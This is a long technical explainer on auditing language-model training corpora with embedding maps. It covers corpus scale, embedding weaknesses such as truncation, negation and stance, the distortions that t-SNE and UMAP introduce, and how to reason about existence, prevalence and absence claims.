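# What embedding maps can and cannot reveal about training data

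## Training corpora, embedding maps and distant reading

An embedding map is an interactive scatterplot of a text collection. Each point represents one document, and documents with similar content mostly lie near each other, so a person can look over millions of texts at once and open any one of them. Researchers and companies use these maps, and the document clustering behind them, to examine training corpora, the collections of text from which language models learn.

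### What a training corpus contains

A language model learns in stages, each with its own corpus. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (roughly a chunk of a word) in a text, according to the researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). This stage supplies most of the model's knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which describes six open models, lists web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages as the ingredients of one pretraining corpus. About 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic, generated by the team's own software, so a good part of what these models learned from never appeared on any website. Next comes a middle stage with more carefully chosen text, and then fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller corpus that demonstrates the behaviour its developers want.

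Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens of web and general text, source code and mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. At one minute per document, reading them all without a break would take about 7,400 years. Fine-tuning corpora are far smaller but still too large for one person to read. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the Olmo 3 post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining corpus. Reading that much continuously would take about 250 years, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

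Developers leave most of the selection of training text to software. The web portion of the Olmo 3 corpus began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rules about web addresses, length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and another scored their quality, which gave 480 bins. The developers drew the final training text from these bins in proportions based on experiments with small models. Rules like these largely determine what such a corpus contains, and a flaw in one rule can affect billions of documents.

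Outsiders often cannot inspect a model's training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases, or groups of releases, against 24 disclosure requirements. All the models had publicly available weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Thirty-seven met the requirement on the size of the pretraining data, but only three met the one on its composition by domain, two the one on languages, and none the one on overlap with test data, although some had published partial figures. Outside audits are therefore usually limited to the few corpora that developers have released in full.

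### What an audit asks

An audit of a corpus examines what the filtering rules let through and what they removed. Auditors usually check for harmful material, such as private data or dangerous instructions; for questions from benchmarks, the standard tests of models, since a model can answer those from memory; and for skewed coverage, with too much of some subjects, languages or groups of people and too little of others. Islam and Zaman recount a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues of C4, a cleaned web corpus, which found benchmark questions in the text and also found that filtering had disproportionately excluded text associated with minorities.

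Since nobody can read all the documents, an auditor works from shorter descriptions of them: word counts, topic tags, dates, scores. Analysts commonly do this even with small collections. *Texture* (Epperson, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) asked ten people to walk through an analysis of a text dataset that each had already studied. The participants relied on many such derived attributes and had inspected only small samples of the text itself. An embedding is another derived attribute, and has the advantage of reflecting content, not just surface features such as length.

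### From document to map

*Atlas Whitepaper* divides mapmaking into four steps: vectorisation, layout, annotation and presentation. An invented example, a 300-word post from 2016 on a beekeeping forum, can go through all four. Its writer explains how to kill mites by heating oxalic acid until the vapour fills the hive, and warns readers to wear a respirator.

**Vectorisation.** An embedding model turns the post into a list of, say, 768 numbers, called its embedding. The model is a neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with similar content. A person can't interpret the individual numbers, and an embedding is useful only when compared with others. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is at most 1. The post might score 0.85 against another post about mites and 0.30 against a hotel review.

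**Layout.** A projection algorithm, usually t-SNE or UMAP, replaces the 768 numbers with two, a horizontal and a vertical position. It mostly keeps close neighbours close but distorts other distances. The post appears among other beekeeping posts, perhaps on the side nearest to posts about pest control.

**Annotation.** A clustering algorithm groups the post with its neighbours, and a language model or a keyword count supplies a label such as "Beekeeping". The auditor can also attach metadata, such as the post's web address, its date, a classifier's confidence score for its language, or its loss, which measures how badly a trained model predicts the text.

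To present the map, software draws the points, colours and labels on a screen. The auditor zooms in on the label "Beekeeping", points at a dot and reads the post it represents. No auditor has read any of the post before this step, and auditors never read most of the posts on a large map.

### Three tools

Nomic Atlas is a web service from the company Nomic. Users upload a dataset and either supply embeddings or have Nomic compute them. They can then search the text, colour the points by any metadata they supplied, list near-duplicates and browse a hierarchy of clusters. Atlas computes the clusters from the full embeddings, and a language model labels them. Duderstadt and colleagues' main example is a map of 11 million points from Obelics, a collection of web documents with images that the company Hugging Face used to train its model Idefics. They used the map to find erroneous, malformed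 and sensitive documents. They built Atlas themselves, and they withhold many technical details for commercial reasons, including most of how it arranges the points.

*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents a free, open-source tool from Apple that can run entirely in a web browser. Its main strength is filtering. In the demonstration, a map of 196,630 wine reviews appears beside charts of country, price and score, and a selection in any chart immediately filters the map and the other charts. Selecting the United States, France and Italy leaves 140,732 reviews. A user can open an outlying point, read the review, and retrieve the reviews most similar to it (a nearest-neighbour search). On an Apple M1 Pro computer, the tool drew 4 million points at a smooth 60 frames a second and more than 10 million at 25. It finds clusters from positions on the flat map, so any distortion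 in the layout also affects the clusters.

WizMap (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023), an older open-source tool, draws contour lines around dense regions and labels them with keywords that become more specific as the user zooms in. It chooses the keywords by repeatedly dividing the map into quarters and finding the words that distinguish each square from the rest. Users can search the full text, colour points by category, read the document behind a point and, where documents carry dates, move a slider to see how regions fill or empty over time. The largest example holds 3.6 million points, half of them prompts for an image generator and half the resulting images.

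The analysts in the wine and image-generator examples are fictional, and neither team ran a user study. Epperson and colleagues tested their own tool, which combines a map with linked charts, and found that it let participants try out ideas faster and notice new things in data they already knew. This is evidence that the tool is convenient, but none of these evaluations measured whether what people notice on a map is true of the corpus, which is harder to establish.

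Scale also limits embedding maps. Eleven million points would cover about 0.3% of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus. Wang and colleagues mention plotting libraries that can draw billions of points, but every document still needs an embedding and a position, so an auditor of a pretraining corpus will usually map a sample.

### Distant reading

Literary historians had already faced collections too large to read. In *Conjectures on World Literature* (2000), Franco Moretti pointed out that there are thirty thousand nineteenth-century British novels, perhaps sixty thousand, and that nobody has read them all or ever will. He argued that reading more would not solve the problem and proposed "distant reading", in which distance from the text is "a condition of knowledge" because it lets scholars see things much smaller or much larger than a single book. Moretti meant a history assembled from other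 scholars' research, not computation, and he tested his own hypothesis about the spread of the modern novel against more than twenty studies by specialists on four continents. As *The Doxa of Reading* (2017) recounts, the phrase soon came to refer mostly to computational studies of text. In that later sense, distant reading is the study of a large text collection through computed patterns instead of through reading each text, and auditing a corpus with an embedding map is an example. Moretti accepted that this distance loses something, and literary scholars have argued ever since about how much.

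### Existence, prevalence and absence

Someone who has studied a map may want to claim that the corpus contains something, that it contains a certain amount of it, or that it contains none. These claims require very different evidence.

A claim of existence requires only one document that somebody has opened and read, however small the sample or distorted the layout. The finds in Obelics are of this kind. A claim about prevalence, the share of the corpus that has a given property, requires a count, a known total and some idea of the errors in the count. A claim of absence is the hardest to support, because it requires a search of the whole corpus by a method that would have found the thing if it were there. Suppose that 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3 include 100 of some dangerous kind, and an auditor maps a random sample of 11 million. The chance that the sample contains none of the 100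 is about 75%, so the auditor should expect a map without them whether or not they are in the corpus.

The count can contain two kinds of error, which an invented example illustrates. A corpus holds a million documents, 2,000 of which actually give instructions for making a poisonous gas. An auditor finds a suspicious region on the map, builds a search from it, and flags 3,000 documents.

| | Gives such instructions | Does not | Total |
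|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 996,500 | 997,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that really have the property: 1,500 of 3,000, or 50%. The beekeeping post, with its heated acid and its respirator, could easily be among the false alarms. Recall is the share of documents with the property that the search flagged: 1,500 of 2,000, or 75%. The true prevalence is 0.2%, while the raw count of flagged documents would suggest 0.3%. An auditor who knew both error rates could correct the figure:

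prevalence = flagged share × precision ÷ recall = 0.3% × 0.50 ÷ 0.75 = 0.2%

One true hit among the 3,000 flagged documents is enough to show existence, and poor precision only adds reading time. Estimating prevalence requires both precision and recall. A claim of absence depends on recall, which is harder to measure. The auditor can estimate precision by reading a random 200 of the flagged documents and counting the true hits. Estimating recall requires finding what the search missed, which here is 500 of the 997,000 unflagged documents, or about one in 2,000. A random 200 of the unflagged documents would contain none of them nine times out of ten, so an auditor who read that sample would usually be unable to tell this search from a perfect one.

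## What an embedding records about a document and what it drops

Clustering, layout and nearest-neighbour search all use embeddings, not the text. If a model gives almost the same embedding to a recipe for a poison and a warning against it, no later step that uses only embeddings can reliably separate the two. What an audit misses therefore depends first on the embedding model, and largely on the examples used to train it.

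### How a model learns what counts as similar

Most embedding models start as language models and then go through contrastive training on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, or a sentence and its paraphrase. Each pair also comes with texts that don't belong with it, usually taken from other pairs in the same batch. Training adjusts the model so that the embedding of the first text (the anchor) becomes more similar to that of its partner (the positive) and less similar to those of the other texts (the negatives).

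Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, gives a common form of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −log [ exp(s(A, P) / τ) ÷ Σ exp(s(A, D) / τ) ]

Here A is the anchor, P is the positive, s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. The constant τ is small (0.05 in Adeola's experiments). Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and there is only one negative. The loss is 0.13 if the negative's similarity to the anchor is 0.7, but practically zero if it is 0.3. Training therefore adjusts the model almost entirely in response to negatives whose similarity to the anchor is close to or above the positive's, and it doesn't directly teach distinctions that never appear in the training pairs.

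*Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the datasets that usually supply these pairs. Retrieval datasets reward matching a query to a passage on the same subject. Paraphrase and inference datasets mostly reward literal equivalence, as in "A boy is jumping on a skateboard" and "The boy does a skateboarding trick". Few pairs teach a model to separate two texts that share a subject but differ in attitude or intent. Retrieval data can even teach a model to place such texts close together, since a rumour and its refutation may both be good answers to a query about the rumour.

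### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

In an invented example, each embedding has three numbers, of which the first two depend on the subject and the third on the writer's attitude. A text in favour of burning phone masts gets (10, 11, 2), a text against it gets (10, 11, −2), and a text in favour of making cheese at home gets (11, −10, 2). Each has length 15. The two texts about phone masts have a similarity of (100 + 121 − 4) ÷ 225 = 0.96, and the two approving texts have a similarity of (110 − 110 + 4) ÷ 225 = 0.02. These embeddings record attitude, but it hardly affects the similarity because the subject numbers are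 much larger. The same thing can happen in real embeddings, which spread each property over many numbers. A trained classifier may still recover such a property, but a map will not show it, because maps depend on overall similarity.

The scale of similarity scores also differs between models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found that E5 models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly unrelated. A score of 0.8 therefore means little unless the auditor knows how the same model scores unrelated texts, and reusing one model's similarity threshold for test questions with another model is risky.

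### Long documents

Every embedding model processes a limited number of tokens and drops the rest of a longer document, which is called truncation. Adeola's model stops at 1,024 tokens, and many newer ones stop at 8,192. Alternatively, chunking software cuts the document into pieces, embeds each one, and either keeps the embeddings separate or averages them.

In a hypothetical document of 10,000 tokens, divided into twenty chunks of 500, the eighteenth chunk explains how to make a poisonous gas and the other nineteen are about gardening. The eighteenth chunk begins at token 8,501, so a model with either limit never processes it, and the document's embedding is the same as if the instructions weren't there.

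Averaging includes the dangerous chunk but dilutes it. Suppose the gardening chunks have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.3 to the dangerous one. The averaged embedding then has a similarity of 0.44 to the dangerous chunk, while an equally long document only about gardening would score 0.38. Even with a query that matched the dangerous passage perfectly, this document would score only slightly higher than harmless ones, and ordinary differences between gardening documents could easily hide the gap.

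Models that read a long document in one pass don't weight its parts equally either. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in every possible order, and compared the document's embedding with that of each article alone. In both models tested, the first article was markedly better represented than the others, and the second and third were usually represented worst. Every article appeared in every position, so content can't explain the difference. English articles, unlike German ones, stayed well represented in later positions. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and found on one dataset that the embedding of a full text had a similarity of 0.87 to its beginning, 0.75 to its middle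 and 0.73 to its end. The cause is not settled, but *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists proposed explanations, including contrastive training, truncation of the training texts, and writers' habit of putting the main point first.

An auditor can avoid both truncation and dilution by giving every chunk its own point on the map. In the gardening example, this means twenty times as many points. It also separates passages from their context. For example, one chunk may contain a quoted threat, while the sentence condemning it is in the previous chunk. Late chunking is a compromise in which the model processes the whole document first, and the software then averages the token representations within each chunk. Schuhmacher and colleagues found a position effect here too, with the embeddings of later chunks differing more from those the chunks would have had if embedded alone.

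### Subject, source and language

Embeddings are good at separating broad subjects, which is why maps look convincing. They also separate documents by source, sometimes more strongly than by subject. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) clustered summaries of US congressional bills together with senators' tweets, and one source or the other dominated the resulting clusters. In another test, they pooled newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders already labeled with 21 policy subjects, and sorted them into 21 clusters. With MiniLM, a small and popular embedding model, only 27% of the documents belonged to their cluster's most common subject. Removing source information from the embeddings raised this to 41%.

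Language had a larger effect. For German and Italian summaries of the same Swiss court decisions, the multilingual model E5-large ranked the matching summary first only 17.5% of the time. Removing language information from the embeddings raised this to 82.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute the problem partly to contrastive training, in which all the texts in a batch often come from one source. The model is then rarely trained to compare texts from different sources, so their embeddings can end up in different regions.

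Their remedy is a projection that removes every linear trace of a known label and otherwise changes the embeddings as little as possible. It requires a label for each document, which is often practical for web corpora because their documents often come with a web address and a language score. However, the method gave no gain on news articles from dozens of outlets with only a few articles each. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) recovers much of the benefit without labels, but warns that no single metric can establish that such a correction has succeeded.

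Separation by source can help an audit because corrupted pages from one website are likely to form a visible clump. But it also scatters documents on a harmful subject across several regions, one for forum posts, another for news and a third for manuals. An auditor who finds one of these regions may wrongly think they have found all the documents on that subject.

### Negation, facts and stance

Cao tested whether embedding models place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine models rated the negation as more similar than the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth gave a tie. The models did better on a larger set. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases.

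Tests like these can exaggerate the problem. A negation usually changes a word or two, while a paraphrase replaces most of the wording, so a model that responds mainly to wording will fail even if it also registers meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, used a small set of sentences to separate the effects of wording and meaning. When reversals kept the original wording and faithful restatements did not, every reversal scored above every restatement in most comparisons. When both shared the same amount of wording with the original, the two best of nine set-ups ranked a restatement above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. These figures are rough, with only ten pairs in each condition, but they are good evidence that the stronger models do register a reversal. In an ordinary corpus, though, nobody has matched the wording, so an auditor's task is closer to the first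 test.

Changing a fact can also leave an embedding almost unchanged. Adeola had a language model write two versions of each of 8,327 passages, one a near-copy with a single altered fact, such as beryllium for magnesium, and the other a faithful rewrite in a different style. The embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases, with an average similarity of 0.99, against 0.83 for the faithful rewrite. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which accounts for part of the gap, but the altered copies were still closer on average among the shortest rewrites. The embedding model was small, with 80 million parameters, and larger ones may do better. No embedding model can show which version is true, since an embedding depends only on the text and the model.

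*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well a much larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, retrieves arguments for or against a given claim when the query states the desired side. Depending on the dataset, between a third and two-fifths of what it retrieved was on the right subject but the wrong side.

Classifiers do somewhat better than raw similarity suggests. Sun and colleagues tested 14 embedding models on tasks that included detecting political stance, implicit hate speech and political bias in news, and compared them with a baseline that only records which tokens occur in a text. On stance, the baseline scored 73.4% and the best model, OpenAI's large embedding model, scored 83.7%. On implicit hate speech, the same two scored 59.6% and 67.1%. The gap was much wider on political bias, where the baseline scored 41.6% and the best model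 71.5%. The better embeddings therefore hold some information about attitude, though the amount varies by task.

### Three texts about one act

Suppose a corpus contains three short texts about burning phone masts. A forum post urges readers to burn the mast on their street before it makes their children ill. A reply tells readers not to burn the mast on their street, because it won't make their children ill. A newspaper reports that police are investigating the third phone mast fire that month.

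The two forum posts share a subject, a source and most of their words, so they will probably be very close together. The newspaper report is likely to be a little further away, nearer to other crime reports. An auditor might then see one region of forum posts about phone masts and another of news, separated by a gap that is unrelated to danger. A nearest-neighbour search from the incitement would probably return the objection first.

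Philosophers call this the distinction between use and mention. The first writer uses the call to arson, and the others only mention it. Classifiers also confuse the two. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites earlier work on toxic comments, where texts that only quote an offensive phrase are a known source of false alarms. A developer who deleted the whole forum region would remove the reply along with the incitement, leaving the model with less text that argues against arson. Somebody has to read the posts, or have a language model read them, to tell use from mention.

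### What clusters that match the source show

Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, tested how well embeddings suit pretraining data in particular. They worked with the Pile, a public corpus that combines many named sources, including Wikipedia, code and medical text. One of their measures is cluster purity:

purity = average over clusters of (documents from the cluster's most common source ÷ documents in the cluster)

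A cluster of ten documents with eight from Wikipedia has a purity of 0.8. Most of the embeddings produced fairly pure clusters. The purest came from a small language model the team trained on the Pile itself. Gecko, a model built for retrieval, came third.

The team also measured how well clusters group documents with similar loss. Gecko did poorly on this test despite the purity of its clusters, and the small language model's embeddings were clearly best. A third test used the embeddings to choose training data. The team kept the most central example of each cluster, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on those examples, and averaged its scores over 23 tasks.

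| Embedding used to select the data | How it is made | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | | 51.92 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | general-purpose sentence model | 52.85 |
| BERT | language model that fills in masked words | 53.07 |
| Token average | average of the small language model's input tokens | 53.13 |
| Gecko | model trained for retrieval | 53.30 |
| Final-layer average | average of the small language model's last layer | 53.83 |

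The token average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same embedding. The token average still came within 0.2 points of Gecko, so removing redundant training text apparently requires only a coarse measure of similarity. Success at that task is therefore weak evidence that an embedding can support an audit. Sam and colleagues found that some close pairs were alike in theme but very different in content, such as texts about two people from different centuries and countries who both had some connection with government.

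High purity by source shows that neighbours tend to share an origin. The score is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the corpus and on cluster size. If 60% of the documents come from one source, random clusters will score at least about 0.6, and a cluster of two documents can never score below 0.5. Sam and colleagues treat purity as agreement with human judgement, since people chose the sources as distinct kinds of text. Fan and colleagues treat the same tendency as a fault. Both views are reasonable, because an auditor usually wants program code separated from medical abstracts but may well want a newspaper article on immigration next to a bill on immigration. Purity by source can't show whether an embedding separates harmful from harmless documents within a source, since a cluster of only forum posts has a purity of 1 whether they are recipes, threats or both.

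### Steering an embedding towards one property

Many recent embedding models accept an instruction along with the text, such as "Find arguments attacking this claim", so users don't have to rely on the model's default idea of similarity. But the results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B were obtained with such instructions, so the instruction alone did not solve the problem. When Sparacino and colleagues deleted the words for the desired stance from the query, the similarity scores barely changed.

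Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The same team trained the model on arguments, using arguments from the opposing side as negative examples. On a dataset not used in training, the share of results on the wrong side fell from 33.5% to 3.9%. But the model also became worse at matching the subject. On another dataset, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong subject rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, as the model came to rely on words like "supports" and "refutes". More varied training examples reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

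Adeola also fine-tuned a model to respond to facts and ignore style. It then preferred the faithful rewrite in 29% of cases, up from 0.42%, but still failed most of the time. In a separate test with texts in several styles, the share of nearest neighbours that came from the right original dropped from 98.8% to 88.4%. The trade-off can be smaller. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports much better handling of negation after fine-tuning on synthetic examples, with about the same general performance as before.

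An auditor can also steer the map directly. In a method from Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, the user groups a few example documents, and a language model describes what they have in common and writes a note for each further document that fits. The software then blends the embedding of the note into the embedding of the document:

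new embedding = (1 − α) × original + α × note

With α at 0.75, the same 120 product reviews formed regions by product type or by positive and negative opinion, depending on the examples. In a test on 112 research papers, five examples per group raised the average share of a paper's ten nearest neighbours that belonged to its own group from 55% to about 65%. But this requires running the language model on every document, and an auditor who can do that could instead use the model to check each document for the property directly.

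All these methods require the auditor to name the property, or recognise examples of it, in advance. They suit a search for something known, such as incitement, better than open-ended discovery, because a model fine-tuned for one distinction can lose others that nobody thought to preserve. For example, a model trained to ignore style would make it harder to notice a batch of machine-written advertisements that share only their style.

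A more promising approach is to explore with a general embedding, then have a language model read the documents of interest for attitude and intent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the case for this approach but object that the embedding often decides which documents the language model reads. If the auditor sends it only one suspicious region, the model can remove false alarms there, which improves precision, but it can't find the harmful paragraph at token 8,501 of a document that the map placed among the gardening pages.

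## How flattening to two dimensions changes distances, clusters and outliers

Projection to two dimensions can't preserve most of the distances between documents. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) tests several projection methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA), which draws the data from the angle at which it looks most spread out, captured less than 7% of the variation in two dimensions and produced a blur. t-SNE and UMAP produced distinct clusters for subjects such as video games and mathematics. They do this by concentrating on each document's nearest neighbours and ignoring most other distances, so some features of the map come from the method rather than the documents.

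### How t-SNE places a document

t-SNE first converts the distances between embeddings into affinities. The affinity of document j to document i is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² ÷ 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² ÷ 2σᵢ²)

Here d(i,j) is the distance between the two embeddings, the sum runs over every document k other than i, and σᵢ is a scale specific to document i. The affinities to document i add up to 1. Suppose the beekeeping post about mites has only three other documents around it: another post about mites at a squared distance of 1, a post about pest control at 4, and a hotel review at 9. If σ is 1, their affinities to the post are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

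The software chooses a separate σ for each document so that they all have the same perplexity, which is a setting. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the affinities, and it measures the effective number of neighbours. If ten documents share the affinity equally and the rest have none, the perplexity is 10. In the example it is about 1.7. With a perplexity of 30, documents in crowded regions get a smaller σ than documents in remote regions, but all have about 30 effective neighbours.

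Next, t-SNE combines the two directions into one affinity for each pair:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] ÷ 2n

where n is the number of documents. Because the affinities to any document add up to 1, every document keeps a total of at least 1 ÷ 2n, no matter how far it is from the others.

The map has affinities of its own. If mᵢⱼ is the distance between two dots,

qᵢⱼ = (1 + mᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ ÷ Σ (1 + mₖₗ²)⁻¹

with the sum running over all pairs of dots. This formula has one scale for the whole map, and it falls off slowly. At a map distance of 3 the top line is still 0.1, while the input formula with a σ of 1 would have fallen to 0.01. A flat map has far less room for moderately similar documents than a space with 768 dimensions (the crowding problem), and the slow decline lets them sit further apart.

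Finally, the software moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ ÷ qᵢⱼ)

If the map separates two neighbours, so that p = 0.01 but q = 0.001, the pair adds 0.023 to this sum. If it places two distant points close together, so that p = 0.001 but q = 0.01, the pair subtracts 0.002. Such a pair raises the sum only indirectly, because all the q values add up to 1 and a higher q for distant points leaves less for neighbours. t-SNE therefore gives more weight to keeping neighbours together than to keeping distant points apart. The process stops at an arrangement that no small move improves, although a very different one might fit better, so the result also depends on where the dots started.

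### How UMAP differs

UMAP begins with a list of each document's k nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and treats every other document as having no similarity to it. For the documents on the list,

similarity of j to i = exp(−[d(i,j) − d(i,nearest)] ÷ σᵢ)

The software sets σᵢ so that these similarities add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. The nearest neighbour always has a similarity of 1, however far away it is. UMAP then combines the similarities in the two directions, a and b, as a + b − ab, so two documents are linked if either is among the other's nearest neighbours.

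The official aim is to make similarities on the map match these values. That would require repulsion between all pairs of unlinked documents, about half a trillion pairs in a corpus of a million. To save time, the software picks links one by one, pulls the two dots together, and pushes one of them away from a few random dots, five by default. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what this shortcut really aims for. For a link with similarity w, the target similarity on the map is

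target = w ÷ (w + (tᵢ + tⱼ) × r ÷ 2n)

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the total similarities of the two documents, usually close to log₂ k, and r is the number of random dots. In a corpus of a million documents, the added term is about 0.00002. Even a weak link of 0.01 then has a target of 0.998, almost the same as the strongest link. UMAP draws the lists of neighbours and ignores nearly everything else about the distances.

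Damrich and Hamprecht checked this on data about gene activity in the cells of a worm. When they reversed the similarities, so that the furthest neighbour on each list counted most, the map was about as good as before, if not better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a ring that was already two-dimensional, starting from the correct layout, and it squeezed the band of the ring almost to a line. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) proves that UMAP amounts to spectral clustering, a standard way of grouping points by the links between them. The equivalence is exact for one choice of similarity curve and approximate for UMAP's default. It's therefore not surprising that UMAP's maps look clustered.

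UMAP also pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, which makes its clusters more compact. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the larger subjects more clearly, while t-SNE split the subject of countries into individual countries. The number of clusters an auditor counts on a map therefore depends partly on the method.

### Area, dot density and frequency

Fitting a scale to each document removes most of the information about how crowded its region is. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 near-copies of one advertisement, typically 0.05 apart, and 10,000 varied essays on beekeeping, typically 0.8 apart. If the pattern of distances is otherwise the same in both groups, the scale σ will be sixteen times smaller for the advertisements, and the affinities within the two groups will be identical. The map will show two regions of similar size and density, although the advertisements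 are essentially one text repeated. Damrich and Hamprecht cite earlier work in which UMAP spread out dense regions and contracted sparse ones too much.

Dot density doesn't show how common a kind of document is. If recipes make up a large share of a corpus, they will mostly occupy a wider region, not a denser one. A larger group usually takes up more area, but how much depends on the links within the group and on what surrounds it, so twice the area doesn't mean twice as many documents.

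### The same picture from very different data

A map with tight, well-separated clusters suggests that the groups differ strongly. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that this doesn't follow. They measured separation mainly with the silhouette score, which for one document is

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other documents in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the documents in the nearest other cluster. The score for a dataset is the average over all documents. It is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and 0 when documents are no closer to their own cluster than to the next one.

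Suppose a corpus has two clusters, and the squared distance between any two documents is 1 if they are in the same cluster and 9 if they are not. Now suppose we add 100 to every squared distance.

| | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | √1 = 1 | √9 = 3 | 0.67 |
| After adding 100 | √101 = 10.05 | √109 = 10.44 | 0.04 |

In the second dataset, all documents are almost equally far apart and the clusters have nearly vanished, but the t-SNE map is the same. Adding 100 to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of each affinity and every term in its denominator by exp(−100 ÷ 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. The affinities don't change, so σᵢ still matches the perplexity, and every arrangement of dots has the same KL divergence as before. Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change the map either, because σᵢ grows in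 proportion.

When all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. A corpus in which documents on the same subject have a similarity of 0.90, and documents on different subjects 0.50, would give the same t-SNE map as one in which these figures are 0.52 and 0.50, even though subjects are clearly separated in the first corpus and barely separated in the second. An auditor couldn't tell from the map which corpus it came from, but could tell from a sample of similarities between the full embeddings.

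Bergam and colleagues proved that for any clustered dataset, there is another dataset with an arbitrarily low silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. They built one for a dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two datasets' maps were practically indistinguishable. They also took 200 points whose squared distances were all within about 1% of each other and showed that tiny changes to the distances produced strikingly different maps.

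The theorem has limits. The impostor may need almost as many dimensions as there are documents, so a corpus of millions of documents with 768-number embeddings won't usually have an exact impostor. Many users also run PCA before t-SNE, and the maps are then no longer exactly equal, although Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for data with very different silhouettes. The impostor also keeps the order of the distances, so each document has the same nearest neighbour, but the map doesn't show how strongly the documents are grouped.

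None of these proofs covers UMAP, whose formula cancels a constant added to the distances, not to their squares. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the cell data and the impostor, the two maps looked alike but the clusters changed position. UMAP was also very unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points. These experiments used a few datasets, so they are weaker evidence than the theorem, but they support the same conclusion.

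### Outliers disappear and middle points do damage

t-SNE can't show the strangest documents as lone dots far from everything else, as an auditor might hope. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the width of the empty strip between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of the rest of the data (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than that). This ratio has no upper limit in the embeddings, but on a t-SNE map with many points it can't exceed about 3.27, whatever the data, and in practice it was seldom above 0.2.

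The reason is the minimum affinity of 1 ÷ 2n. A remote document keeps at least that much affinity to the others, because its affinities must add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour is nothing like it. But a remote dot on the map has very little affinity to the rest. This mismatch pulls the outlier towards the other dots until it is close to some of them.

In one test, the team used financial activity data for 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 numbers per user. The fraudulent users stood apart in the original data. PCA kept most of them separate, while t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else. PCA is therefore sometimes the better choice for finding outliers, even though it blurred the Wikipedia paragraphs together.

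A second test used embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five subjects, produced by the language model RoBERTa. The team added 1,100 far outliers, about one for every two articles. The outliers blended in with the other points, and the map still showed the five subjects as clearly as before. The team then tried 220 points of another kind, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles, and these halved the map's silhouette score.

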